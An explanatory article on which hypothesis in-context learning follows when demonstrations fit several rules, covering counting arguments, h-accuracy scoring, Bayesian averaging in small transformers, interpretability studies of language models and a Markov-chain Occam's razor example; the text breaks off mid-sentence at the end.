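# Which hypothesis in-context learning picks when demonstrations are ambiguous

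## What makes a set of demonstrations ambiguous

In-context learning, in the standard sense, is a model's use of examples in its prompt to perform a task, with no change to its weights, the numbers set by training. A user who types "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →" into a language model such as OpenAI's GPT-3 will usually get "dog", although the prompt never mentions translation. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), who give this example in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, point out that some researchers use the term more loosely, for any learning from a prompt.

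A demonstration is an input with its label, and the query is the new input at the end, which the model must label. The French words leave little doubt about what the user wants, but many prompts are ambiguous. Suppose the demonstrations are positive film reviews labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews labelled 0, and the query is a positive restaurant review. The answer is 1 if the labels track sentiment and 0 if they track topic.

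A hypothesis is a function from inputs to labels that could have produced the demonstrations. Sentiment and topic are two hypotheses here. Demonstrations are ambiguous, or "underspecified" in many papers, when two or more hypotheses fit them equally well. The positive restaurant review is a disambiguating query because the hypotheses that fit the demonstrations give it different labels. The person who wrote the prompt probably had one of the two in mind, but you can't tell which from the demonstrations.

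### Why data alone never settle the choice

A review can be described by three yes-or-no facts: whether it is positive, whether it is about a film, and whether it is long. This gives eight kinds of review. A hypothesis assigns 0 or 1 to each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 hypotheses, which are the Boolean functions of three bits. If the demonstrations include long and short positive film reviews and long and short negative restaurant reviews, they fix the labels for four kinds and leave the other four free, so 2⁴ = 16 hypotheses still fit. Reading the demonstrations more carefully would not narrow these down.

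Four of the sixteen ignore length:

| Kind of review | Label in the demonstrations | Sentiment | Topic | Positive *and* film | Positive *or* film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, film | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Negative, restaurant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Positive, restaurant | none | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative, film | none | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The other twelve use length, for example by following sentiment in long reviews and topic in short ones. Most of them would not occur to anyone, but they all fit the demonstrations. For each of the four unseen kinds of review, eight of the sixteen hypotheses give label 1 and the other eight give label 0.

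The functions that fit the demonstrations always split evenly over the label of an unseen input. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the general count. With n possible inputs, k possible labels and m inputs already seen, kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit, and kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them give each possible label to any unseen input. If a learner's prior (the weight each hypothesis has before the demonstrations) is the same for all 256 functions, its posterior (the weight after the demonstrations) is the same for the 16 that fit and zero for the rest. The learner then gives each label a 50% chance for the restaurant review, the same as before it saw any data.

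So a learner that does better than this, or just differently, must favour some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well. Whatever causes this preference is called its inductive bias. A learner needs such a bias to generalise at all, so the term is not a criticism.

Demonstrations can fit more than one hypothesis even when one seems more sensible. Ebtekar and colleagues give an example in arithmetic modulo 19, where a function returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11, and the task is to predict its output for 0. Almost everyone would guess 0, on the hypothesis f(x) = x, but f(x) = x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) fits the same three points and gives 9. Preferring the first hypothesis may well be wise, but the three points don't justify that preference. Calling the first hypothesis "simple" doesn't justify it either, because any prior counts as a preference for simplicity under a suitably chosen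 description language. A claim of simplicity bias therefore needs a stated measure of simplicity.

Logic alone does not guarantee that experience with earlier learning problems will resolve the ambiguity either. The same counting argument applies to a sequence of problems. If every continuation of the sequence has equal weight, the problems already solved provide no information about the next one.

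This is less of a problem in practice than it first appears. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that no free lunch theorems rest on very strong assumptions about the lack of structure in the labels, such as a uniform distribution over all labellings, whereas the problems people care about share a lot of structure. A model whose inductive bias matches that structure can do very well. The counting argument is consistent with this. It shows only that the success must come partly from something other than the demonstrations. For in-context learning, the obvious candidate is the training that set the model's weights.

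### Ambiguous tasks, ambiguous inputs and wrong labels

Two other troubles look like ambiguous demonstrations and call for different remedies.

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa et al., 2022) distinguishes an ambiguous task from a clear task with an ambiguous input. Its example of an ambiguous input is the sentence "the nurse handed the doctor her phone". The question of whose phone it was is clear, but the sentence doesn't contain the answer. Similarly, a film review that reads only "I have never seen anything like it" is hard to sort by sentiment, even though the task is clear. In the film and restaurant demonstrations, the task itself is ambiguous, because the rule is uncertain even if every review is clear.

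Noisy labels are a third source of ambiguity. Some demonstrations carry labels that the true rule would not give, such as a furious restaurant review mistakenly marked 1. In one experiment, Garg and colleagues create noise by adding a random number to each output. Noise causes problems for any learner that discards a hypothesis after a single misfit. The online AI textbook ArtInt warns that, in one such method, one misclassified example can disrupt the whole system because it may eliminate the true hypothesis. With noisy labels, fit is therefore a matter of degree, and two hypotheses compete when they fit the demonstrations about equally well.

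More demonstrations help against noise because mistakes tend to average out, but they reduce ambiguity only if the competing hypotheses predict different labels for them. A thousand more positive film reviews labelled 1 would not help separate sentiment from topic, while one correctly labelled positive restaurant review would show which of the two determines the label. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that added context does not increase a formal measure of task ambiguity on average. This result still allows for additions that do not reduce ambiguity at all.

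*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) directly compares ambiguous and unambiguous demonstrations on tasks where a model completes pairs, such as a country and a sport or a company and a person. Each task has one pool of demonstrations that several rules could explain and another that identifies a single rule. With queries drawn from the same distribution, accuracy was consistently higher when the two, four or eight demonstrations came from the second pool. The gap generally widened with more demonstrations.

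A set of demonstrations can be unambiguous even if some of them would be ambiguous alone. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) describes a test in which Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, turned present-tense verbs into the past tense. Some verbs, such as "put", have the same form in both tenses, so those demonstrations also fit the hypothesis "copy the word". When seven of the ten demonstrations used such verbs, the other three still ruled out copying, and the model answered 95% of queries correctly.

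A model can also err when the demonstrations are unambiguous. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the pairs "Siri: Apple" and "Hwasong-6: North Korea", followed by "Bluesmobile", the car from *The Blues Brothers*. The correct answer was the producer, Dodge, but the model answered "America". North Korea is both the producer of the Hwasong-6 missile and its country, so that pair fits either hypothesis, but the first pair rules out country because Apple is not one. The model failed to use this evidence, so its error doesn't show a preference between hypotheses that fit equally well.

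### The test, and how to read its score

To find out which hypothesis a model follows, researchers give it ambiguous demonstrations and check how it labels disambiguating queries. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) formalize this in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, with the film and restaurant reviews as their example. They choose two hypotheses, h₁ and h₂, and pick demonstrations on which both give the recorded label. Each prompt contains sixteen demonstrations, eight for each label, in random order. The two hypotheses disagree on every query. On half the queries, h₁ gives label 1 and h₂ gives 0, and on the other half the labels are reversed.

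The score is h-accuracy, the share of disambiguating queries that the model answers as hypothesis h would:

h-accuracy = (number of disambiguating queries x for which f(x) = h(x)) ÷ (number of disambiguating queries)

where f(x) is the label the model gives. "Accuracy" is a slightly unfortunate word for this, because neither hypothesis is the correct one. An h₁-accuracy of 90% means that the model agreed with h₁ nine times in ten. With only two labels, h₂-accuracy must then be 10%.

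Forgetting this makes results easy to misread. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues used the demonstrations [2, 5] → 2 and [4, 3] → 4, which fit both "take the even number" and "take the first number". The model scored 0% on taking the even number. When they replaced the second demonstration with [3, 4] → 4, which fits only the even-number rule, it scored 94% on the same queries. They describe the 0% as a failure caused by ambiguity, but it looks more like a complete preference for "take the first number", which fits the original demonstrations equally well.

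Scores near 0% or 100% are easy to interpret, but a score of 50% has at least three explanations. The model may have no preference and effectively answer each query at random. It may mix hypotheses, following sentiment after one set of demonstrations and topic after another, or sentiment for long reviews and topic for short ones. Or it may give every query the same label. Suppose there are 1,200 queries, 600 positive restaurant reviews and 600 negative film reviews. A model that always answers 1 agrees with the sentiment hypothesis on the first 600 and with the topic hypothesis on the other 600, so it scores 50% on both.

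Label bias is common enough that researchers have to guard against it. *Beyond Performance* (2024) defines it as a tendency to give certain answers higher probability regardless of the input. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) lists three known forms: bias towards the most frequent label in the prompt, the most recent label, and words that were common in the model's training text. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) reports that another form, which depends on the subject area of the texts, kept models at chance-level performance on many tasks regardless of the demonstrations. One remedy is calibration, in which the experimenter gives the model an input with no content, such as "N/A", checks which label it favours, and corrects for that bias. Si and colleagues use this method and also shuffle and balance their demonstrations.

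A less familiar cause of the same pattern is a rule that combines both features. The hypothesis "positive *and* film" fits all the demonstrations and gives 0 to every disambiguating query, while "positive *or* film" also fits them and gives 1 to every one. A model that consistently followed either rule would score 50% and look undecided. Scoring positive restaurant reviews and negative film reviews separately would show that it gives them all the same label. A model that gives every input the same label would produce the same scores, but new positive film reviews and negative restaurant reviews would distinguish the two cases, because only the model following a rule would label them all correctly.

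The arithmetic also works only if the model gives one of the permitted labels. Some smaller models that Tamkin and colleagues tested answered "Z" when the choices were X and Y. *When Context Misleads* (2026) also uses queries on which two rules disagree. It counts replies that match neither rule separately and leaves them out of its main score, which is sensible if their number is also reported.

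### Transformers trained on functions, and language models given text

Researchers run this test on two different kinds of model. The first is a small transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, trained from scratch only on functions. Garg and colleagues introduced the usual setup. They choose a function class, which is a family of functions with a probability distribution over its members. In their main case the functions are linear, f(x) = w·x, where each input x is 20 numbers and the weights w are drawn from a Gaussian distribution. For each training sequence they draw a new w and new inputs, compute the outputs, and write out x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂) and so on. The model predicts each output from the pairs before it, and training reduces the squared error. Their model had 9.5 million parameters and was trained for 500,000 steps of 64 sequences each, or 32 million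 different functions. At test time the model's own weights stay fixed, and it has to infer a new function from the demonstrations alone.

Ambiguity arises in this setup whenever there are fewer demonstrations than input dimensions. Two dimensions are enough to see it. If the only demonstration is x = (1, 1) with output 2, then the weights (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2) all fit, along with infinitely many others. For the query (1, −1) those three predict 0, 2 and −2. But the experimenter knows the distribution from which w came, so there is a best prediction in terms of expected squared error: the average over all weights that fit, which under the Gaussian is the prediction of the shortest such vector, here (1, 1). Garg and colleagues found that their trained model came close to this ideal. When a query pointed in a direction about which the demonstrations held no information, it predicted roughly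 0, as it should. (They trained other models on sparse functions, which depend on few coordinates, and for those the best guess is different.)

The setup is attractive because an experimenter can change the training mixture (the function classes in the training sequences and their proportions), train again, and see whether the preference changes. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) varied the number of distinct regression tasks in training. With few tasks, the model behaved as though those were the only tasks that existed. Above a threshold, it behaved like ridge regression, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior over all linear functions, including ones absent from training. Because the researchers had deliberately varied task diversity, they could attribute the difference to it.

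It is much less certain what we can learn about language models from such models. Garg and colleagues call the question open, and *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) describes a "significant gap" between problems like linear regression and the behaviour of models trained on large bodies of text. Even in the toy setting, the learned procedure may generalise less than it appears to. In *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024) found that all their small transformers had "boundary values" that limited how far they generalised. Training on a wider range of values pushed the boundaries out but made the models less precise.

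The second kind of study gives demonstrations in text to an unmodified pretrained language model. This tests the systems people use, on inputs they might plausibly give, and can establish that a model prefers one feature to another in a particular prompt. It is much less able to show what causes the preference, because the training text is vast and usually unpublished, and few researchers can afford to change it and retrain the model. Si and colleagues found clear preferences in GPT-3, a model several generations behind those now in use, but say they have no conclusion about how these arise from pretraining. Comparing two versions of GPT-3 could not identify the cause, because the versions differed both in their pretraining data and in whether they had further training to follow instructions. The experimenter also has to guess which hypotheses are worth testing, and the model may be following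 one that was not tested.

*From Words to Numbers* (2024) shows that pretrained models, including GPT-3 and Claude 3, can perform linear and non-linear regression on numerical examples in a prompt without being trained specifically for it. An experimenter can therefore give the same ambiguous set of number pairs to a pretrained language model and to a small transformer trained on a known distribution of functions. That distribution determines a best answer to compare with the small transformer's, but there is no such reference for the language model.

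## Choosing one hypothesis or averaging over several

If a model's labels agree with the sentiment hypothesis on every disambiguating query, the model may have chosen that hypothesis, or it may be answering with a weighted average of the predictions of several hypotheses.

The film and restaurant reviews show how labels alone can mislead. Suppose a learner's posterior is 0.4 for sentiment, 0.3 for topic and 0.3 for the rule "positive *and* film". For a positive restaurant review, only sentiment gives label 1, so label 1 gets probability 0.4 and label 0 gets 0.6. For a negative film review, only topic gives label 1, so label 0 gets 0.7. If the learner always answers with the likelier label, it answers 0 to both. Its labels then match "positive *and* film" on every query, although it gives that rule less weight than sentiment. An experimenter who looked only at the labels would wrongly conclude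 that the learner had picked that rule.

### Why an ideal predictor averages

Suppose that each training sequence begins with a hypothesis h drawn from a prior, and that h then produces the labels. After the demonstrations D, the probability of label y for query x is

p(y | x, D) = Σₕ p(y | x, h) · p(h | D)

The first factor is one hypothesis's prediction, and the second is that hypothesis's posterior. The result is the posterior predictive distribution. It follows from the rules of probability and requires no assumptions about how a model works inside. A model that has learned its training distribution perfectly must produce it, because any other prediction has a higher average loss. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, call such a model a Bayesian predictor and test how closely real transformers resemble it.

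The ideal model's output depends on the loss. Language models train on next-token loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. On average, this loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones, so the ideal output is a distribution over labels, such as 0.6 for one and 0.4 for the other.

Small transformers trained on functions usually output a single number and learn by minimizing squared error. If the possible outputs have mean m and variance v, a guess of a has expected squared error (a − m)² + v, so the best guess is m, the posterior mean. When two hypotheses with equal posteriors predict 3 and −3, the best output is 0, which neither predicts. Averaging is therefore much easier to detect in these transformers than in language models, because the output falls between the two predictions. In a language model, the experimenter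 has to look at the probabilities, since the top label is only enough to tell which side of 50% they fall on.

Panwar and colleagues apply the formula to a training mixture of m function classes, where class i supplies a share αᵢ of the training sequences. The ideal prediction for a prompt P is

M(P) = β₁M₁(P) + … + βₘMₘ(P), with βᵢ = αᵢpᵢ(P) ÷ (α₁p₁(P) + … + αₘpₘ(P))

Here Mᵢ(P) is the best prediction for someone who knows that the function comes from class i, pᵢ(P) is the probability density of the prompt under that class, and βᵢ is the posterior of the class. The averaging happens twice, over the functions within each class and then over the classes. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) calls the second step a qualitatively harder computation, because the class posteriors themselves require a sum over all the functions in each class. (That sum also penalises flexible classes,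 an effect that Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, liken to a preference for the simplest sufficient explanation.)

Averaging over hypotheses and picking one give the same result when there are enough informative demonstrations. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, the posterior concentrates around the true task as demonstrations accumulate, as long as training gave that task a non-zero probability. How quickly this happens depends on the training distribution.

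Demonstrations reduce ambiguity on average, but a single demonstration can increase it. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* criticises earlier theory for overlooking unequal priors and so implying that demonstrations always reduce ambiguity. If one hypothesis starts with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.1, a demonstration that is nine times as probable under the second leaves both at 0.5.

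### A mixture with a known average

Testing whether a transformer averages over hypotheses requires a mixture whose correct average can be computed and differs clearly from any single hypothesis. Panwar and colleagues built one from two classes of linear functions with ten weights each. The first weight is fixed at +3 in one class and −3 in the other, and the remaining nine are drawn from a standard Gaussian in both. Half the training prompts came from each class. The transformer had 12 layers, and its training closely followed that of Garg and colleagues.

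A single demonstration shows what the ideal predictor does here. Its first input coordinate is x₁ = 0.5, the squares of the other nine coordinates sum to 9, and its output is y = 1.5.

In the +3 class, the first coordinate contributes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 to the output, and the other nine must contribute 0. In the −3 class, it contributes −1.5, and the others must make up 3. Because their weights are standard Gaussian, the contribution of those nine coordinates is Gaussian too, with mean 0 and variance 9. Leaving out a constant that both classes share, the densities are

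+3 class: exp(−0² ÷ 18) = 1

−3 class: exp(−3² ÷ 18) ≈ 0.607

The classes had equal prior probabilities, so the posterior probability of the +3 class is 1 ÷ 1.607 ≈ 0.622 and that of the −3 class is 0.378. The averaged first weight is 0.622 × 3 − 0.378 × 3 ≈ 0.73.

The averaged function has a first weight of 0.73, which no function in either class has. It still fits the demonstration exactly because it is an average of two linear functions that do. For the query (1, 0, …, 0), the output is the first weight. A learner that picks the likelier class predicts 3, which is exactly right 62% of the time and off by 6 otherwise, for an expected squared error of 13.6. The averaging learner predicts 0.73, which is never right, but its expected squared error is only 8.5.

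More evidence moves the average towards one class. Four demonstrations like this one, with their remaining coordinates at right angles to each other, would raise the posterior of the +3 class to 0.88 and the averaged first weight to about 2.3.

Panwar and colleagues could not read the transformer's weights for the task directly, so they inferred them from its predictions. They held the demonstrations fixed, collected the model's outputs for 20 test inputs, and solved for the ten weights that would produce those outputs. They then compared these weights with the posterior mean of the mixture.

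The two were almost identical at every prompt length. With no demonstrations, the implied first weight was about 0, halfway between the classes. It moved to +3 or −3 as demonstrations from one class accumulated. The model's prediction errors also followed those of the mixture's posterior mean and reached zero at ten demonstrations, when there are as many equations as unknown weights.

The researchers also measured the squared difference between the implied weights and the ideal ones. This difference would be large on short prompts if the model guessed +3 on some and −3 on others, a pattern that an average over many prompts could hide. The match in errors is also informative, because a predictor's excess squared error over the ideal equals the mean squared distance between their predictions. A model can therefore match the ideal error across the mixture only by making nearly the same predictions.

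Two further experiments are, to my reader's benefit, easy to check by hand.

In one experiment, every demonstration had x₁ = 0, so the first weight didn't affect the outputs and the demonstrations gave no information about the class. The implied first weight stayed near 0 however many demonstrations the prompt contained, whereas a model that picks a class would have had a weight of +3 or −3. In the other, the researchers trained a new model with two thirds of its prompts from the +3 class. With an empty or uninformative prompt, its implied first weight was about 1, which is the average over the training mixture (⅔ × 3 − ⅓ × 3).

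This is strong evidence for averaging, but in a case that is very easy to analyze, with two classes and an exact solution. Panwar and colleagues also trained transformers on mixtures that included sparse functions, decision trees and small neural networks. Those models performed about as well on each class as models trained on that class alone. This shows that they could tell the classes apart, but it is much weaker evidence of what they did when the demonstrations fit several classes equally well. Some models do not follow the Bayesian predictor at all on functions from outside the training mixture.

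Related work finds similar weighting. Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026), in *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, trained transformers to decide between two hypotheses and found that they approximate the best summary of the evidence "up to some monotonic transformation". The models therefore rank the evidence correctly but may distort its scale. Correct ranking is enough to pick the likelier hypothesis, but averaging with the right weights also requires the correct scale. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) models a transformer's behaviour as a weighted average of two predictors, one that has memorised the training tasks and one that assumes the full distribution behind them. This average predicts behaviour well throughout training without access to the transformer's network weights.

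### Selecting an algorithm

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, describe something that sounds like the opposite of averaging. On their view, one transformer can contain several standard learning algorithms and select one to suit the prompt, as a statistician would. They prove that suitable weights exist for two ways of doing this:

- **Pre-ICL testing** computes a simple statistic of the demonstrations and chooses accordingly. In their example, the network checks whether the labels are all 0 or 1. If so it runs logistic regression, a standard method for two-way classification, and otherwise it runs ordinary least squares.
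- **Post-ICL validation** splits the demonstrations into two parts, fits several algorithms to one part, and compares their errors on the other.

They also trained transformers and checked whether anything like selection emerged. One model was trained on linear functions with noisy outputs, where the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 in some prompts and 0.5 in others. For a single known noise level, the best method is ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and the best penalty grows with the noise. With 20 input dimensions and 20 demonstrations, the best penalties are 0.01 and 0.25. This model came close to the best ridge regression at both noise levels, while transformers trained on a single noise level did well on that level and worse on the other. Another model, trained on both regression and classification, approached the best method for each.

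These results show that a transformer adapts to the prompt, but an averaging model does too. Bai and colleagues note that the best predictor for mixed noise levels is a mixture of ridge regressions whose proportions depend on the demonstrations. The selection account is also closer to averaging than its name suggests, because their validation mechanism outputs a weighted average when several candidates have validation errors within a small margin of the best.

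Panwar and colleagues reply that the model needs no separate selection step. In the mixture formula, the class posteriors shift as demonstrations arrive, so the model recognises the task and solves it in one computation. They add that their model matches the ideal at all prompt lengths, while the guarantee of Bai and colleagues is for long prompts. Under that guarantee, the gap from the best possible error shrinks in proportion to (log K ÷ N)^(1/3), for K noise levels and N demonstrations, so the guarantee is weak when N is small.

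Telling the two views apart requires candidates that fit the demonstrations about equally well but predict very different outputs. Regression versus classification is a poor choice because a few labels such as 0.37 rule out classification. Noise levels are not much better, since two ridge regressions with different penalties often make similar predictions. The +3 and −3 classes work well. After the demonstration worked through above, a model that picks one class uses a first weight of 3, while a model that averages uses 0.73.

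The validation mechanism is harder to exclude, because it could also blend two tied classes and land near 0 when x₁ = 0. But it cannot split an empty prompt or a single demonstration into two parts. Validation error also doesn't depend on the training shares, so by itself it would not produce a first weight of 1 after training on a two-thirds mixture. Averaging is the better description of this small transformer's outputs. The network could well compute them by working out a prediction for each class and then blending the predictions, but Panwar and colleagues treated their models as black boxes and left this open.

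### Inside language models given ambiguous prompts

For a language model there is no exact average to compare with, but researchers can look inside it for signs of competing tasks.

The function vector, an internal representation of the task that forms at the end of the prompt, may show whether a model chooses one hypothesis or averages over several. Certain attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another, produce this vector. Adding it to the model's internal activity on a prompt without demonstrations can make the model perform the task.

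In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how several demonstrations combine into one function vector, mainly in Gemma-2 2B. They extracted a vector for each demonstration by letting the final position attend only to that demonstration and the query. They reconstructed the full prompt's vector as a weighted sum of these vectors, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (1 would mean the same direction). Injecting the reconstructed vector recovered most of the original's effect.

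The researchers next mixed ambiguous and unambiguous demonstrations at roughly two to one. In a past-tense task, three of the ten demonstrations were unambiguous. When the researchers blocked information from passing between demonstrations, those three received 32% of the relevant attention, close to their 30% share of the demonstrations. Without the block, they received 61%. In most of the ambiguous tasks, the demonstrations mattered more than the query in directing attention to the unambiguous examples. The main exception was tasks involving capitalisation.

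An ideal learner would do something similar, since only the unambiguous demonstrations separate the hypotheses. But a weighted sum over demonstrations differs from a weighted average over hypotheses. Later layers could turn a blended vector into a single task or keep it blended. Wang and colleagues say that the combination is not obviously winner-take-all where the function vector forms, and they do not rule out competition elsewhere in the model. Their prompts also contain enough evidence to identify the task, so the study covers how a model uses such evidence but not what it does without it.

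In their study of the "Bluesmobile" error, Yang and colleagues examined different components. They found attention heads whose outputs describe the task when translated into words, and called them lexical task heads. For a question about the capital of Japan, these heads yield words like "cities", and for antonyms they yield "opposite". They influence other heads that retrieve the answer.

In an analysis of ambiguity that they call exploratory, Yang and colleagues compared prompts containing the misleading pair "Hwasong-6: North Korea" with prompts containing only clear pairs, such as "Gmail: Google". Both kinds of prompt had the same number of pairs and the same queries. With the misleading pair, fewer of the heads for the intended task (naming a product's producer) were active, and their activity was weaker. The heads for the competing task (naming its country) were more active. This shift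 looks more like blending the two tasks than switching from one to the other, though a head's activity is not a probability.

They have causal evidence for one part of the explanation, that a weak signal for the right task can cause errors. When they took prompts that had failed and replaced the activity of the intended task's heads with amplified activity from successful prompts, the model answered some of those prompts correctly. As they added demonstrations, the number of lexical task heads or the strength of their output rose with accuracy in 14 of 17 tasks. They suggest that these heads may be part of how a model accumulates evidence.

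If so, the accumulation is imperfect. An ideal learner would have given the country task almost no weight after "Siri: Apple", but the model gave it more. It may be blending the tasks that individual demonstrations suggest, without discarding tasks that don't fit all the demonstrations.

### When there are too many hypotheses to average

Averaging over two classes of linear functions takes little computation. Gagnon, Elmoznino and colleagues argue in *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive* (2025) that the general case is much harder. A short or vague context is consistent with many hypotheses, and the ideal prediction must account for all of them. Yet a transformer uses roughly the same amount of computation on every token. They argue that this is too little for ambiguous contexts and more than necessary for clear ones. A better design would adjust its computation to the ambiguity,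 much as people fall back on rules of thumb or look for more information.

To test this, Gagnon and colleagues built MetaHMM, a family of about 12,000 hidden Markov models built from a shared set of parts. Each is a small random machine that moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at every step. They could compute the exact posterior predictive distribution for any sequence. They trained transformers of four sizes on sequences of 200 symbols and measured how far the transformers' predictions were from the exact ones.

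The models were almost perfect at first, got worse over the next few symbols, and then improved steadily as the context grew. The researchers suggest that the models start well because they have memorised how common each symbol is, which stops working once there are too many possible sequences. This early drop in performance appeared at every model size. Training the models on more short sequences brought no significant improvement.

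The proposed remedy averages over a sample of hypotheses instead of all of them. One network draws S guesses at the hidden task, a second predicts the next symbol under each guess, and the final prediction is the mean of the S predictions. This improved the predictions of a transformer with 1.1 million parameters, and more samples improved them further. With five samples, it did about as well as an ordinary transformer with 6.3 million parameters, not counting the parameters of the network that draws the guesses. Sampling made the largest transformer's predictions worse, however many samples were tried. Larger models also made smaller errors in short contexts without sampling. The difficulty is therefore real at the sizes tested, but the case for a special remedy weakens as the models grow.

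The bump seems to conflict with the near-perfect averaging that Panwar and colleagues found on even the shortest prompts. The most likely reason is that a task with 12,000 machines is harder than one with two linear classes. Panwar and colleagues claim Bayesian behaviour only for "high-capacity" transformers, which they define informally as models large enough for the task at hand. That makes the claim hard to refute, because one can always blame a failure on the model's size. They report such a failure on functions built from random cosine waves, where their model did well with one or four input dimensions but much worse than the baseline with ten.

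*Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) identifies a further obstacle but uses "ambiguity" differently. Gagnon and colleagues call a context ambiguous when many hypotheses remain, whereas Zucchet and colleagues call it ambiguous when many next tokens are possible. A fair die is ambiguous in the second sense even to someone who knows exactly how it works. Both kinds of ambiguity are present when the remaining hypotheses predict different tokens.

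Zucchet and colleagues measure ambiguity by the effective support size, the exponential of the distribution's entropy, which equals k when k tokens are equally likely. They analyse the last layer of a language model, which turns an internal vector of length h into probabilities over a vocabulary of d tokens, and find that ambiguity makes learning harder in four ways:

| What ambiguity affects | Result for k equally likely tokens |
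|---|---|
| Storage | The number of contexts the layer can store is proportional to hd ÷ k |
| Vector length | h ≥ 2k is enough to represent every such distribution exactly, if the rest of the network supplies ideal vectors |
| Speed of learning | Early progress is proportional to 1 ÷ k, and late in training the remaining error is roughly proportional to k |
| Noise from seeing one sampled token at a time | Adds an error that is zero for k = 1 and grows with k towards a ceiling |

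They then trained a transformer with 4 million parameters on text in which the next word depended only on the previous two, so that they knew the true probabilities. Among contexts that appeared equally often, the model was less accurate on the more ambiguous ones. It typically erred by giving probability to words that could not come next. Longer internal vectors helped mainly with the ambiguous contexts, as the theory predicts, while more training helped with all contexts.

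This matters little for a test with two labels. A split of 0.6 to 0.4 has an effective support size of 1.96, which is tiny compared with a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. The issue matters more when the competing hypotheses lead to many different answers, as with prompts that ask for a person or a place. A model that averages badly on such prompts may give some probability to answers that no hypothesis that fits the demonstrations would produce.

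The evidence from real language models is less direct, because the true probabilities of natural text are unknown. Zucchet and colleagues used the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model as a stand-in for the true probabilities and measured how far the 1-billion-parameter version departed from it. Among contexts of similar estimated frequency, the smaller model again departed further on the more ambiguous ones. The exceptions included rare contexts on which the two models agreed closely, where prediction relied on copying from earlier in the text. Zucchet and colleagues expect the problem to be smaller in larger models, though some of the distribution remains unmodelled even at the largest scale.

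## When trained transformers prefer the simpler class of functions

A model that averages over hypotheses can prefer simple ones, even if simple and complex functions were equally common in its training. The effect is easiest to study with nested classes, where every function in the simpler class also belongs to the more complex one, so data from the simpler class always fit both. The simpler class is the one with fewer free parameters.

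### Markov chains of two orders

Deora and colleagues built nested classes from Markov chains, random sequences in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the last few symbols. In an order-1 chain they depend on the last symbol, and in an order-3 chain on the last three. With three possible symbols, an order-1 chain needs three rows of probabilities, one for each possible last symbol, and an order-3 chain needs 27, one for each possible triple. The three probabilities in a row add up to 1, so each row has two free parameters. An order-1 chain therefore has 6 parameters, and an order-3 chain has 54.

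Every order-1 chain is also an order-3 chain in which the nine rows for triples ending in the same symbol are identical. The sequence so far serves as the demonstrations, in place of labelled pairs, and the model must predict the next symbol.

Suppose a sequence ends in CBA. Earlier in the sequence, A appeared 100 times and C followed it 60 times, while CBA appeared 11 times and C followed it 8 times. The order-1 hypothesis gives C a probability of about 60 ÷ 100 = 0.60, a bigram statistic because it comes from counting pairs. The order-3 hypothesis gives 8 ÷ 11 ≈ 0.73, a tetragram statistic because it comes from counting groups of four. Comparing the probability the model assigns to C with these two estimates shows which one it follows.

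Deora and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on sequences of 300 symbols, each from a new Markov chain that was equally likely to be of order 1 or order 3. On unseen chains, they measured how far the model's probabilities were from the bigram, trigram and tetragram statistics and from equal probabilities. After enough training, the model was closest to the bigram statistics on order-1 chains and to the tetragram statistics on order-3 chains. A second model, trained on orders 1 and 2, also matched the statistics of the correct order for each.

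Short sequences test this preference better than long ones, because on order-1 data the tetragram statistics approach the bigram ones as the counts grow. On this data, the predictions of a model trained on sequences of 400 symbols stayed close to the bigram statistics at every length tested, and were far from the tetragram statistics when the sequence was short.

The order-3 test is needed as a control. One very small transformer in the study learned bigram statistics but never learned tetragram statistics, so on order-1 data alone it would have wrongly appeared to have a strong preference for the simpler class.

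### Why equal shares still favour the simpler class

The mixture formula in the previous section gives the posterior odds of the two classes for a sequence X:

odds of order 1 to order 3 = (α₁ ÷ α₃) × (p(X | order 1) ÷ p(X | order 3))

Here p(X | order s) is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the sequence averaged over all chains of that order. Deora and colleagues used equal training shares, so the first factor is 1 and any preference must come from the second.

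An example with two coins shows how the second factor can favour the simpler class. In the simple class, the coins share one unknown bias, and in the complex class each has its own. All biases are equally likely beforehand. Each coin lands heads ten times in ten tosses. Both classes include the hypothesis that both coins always land heads, which fits perfectly. But averaged over all biases, the simple class gives these results a probability of 1/21, and the complex class gives them 1/11 × 1/11 = 1/121. The first probability is almost 6 times the second because the complex class puts most of its probability on pairs of coins that differ. If the second coin had landed tails ten times, the complex class would still give 1/121, while the simple class would give about 1 in 3.9 million.

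This effect is known as the Bayesian Occam's razor. For Markov chains with V symbols and sequences of length T, Deora and colleagues use a standard approximation:

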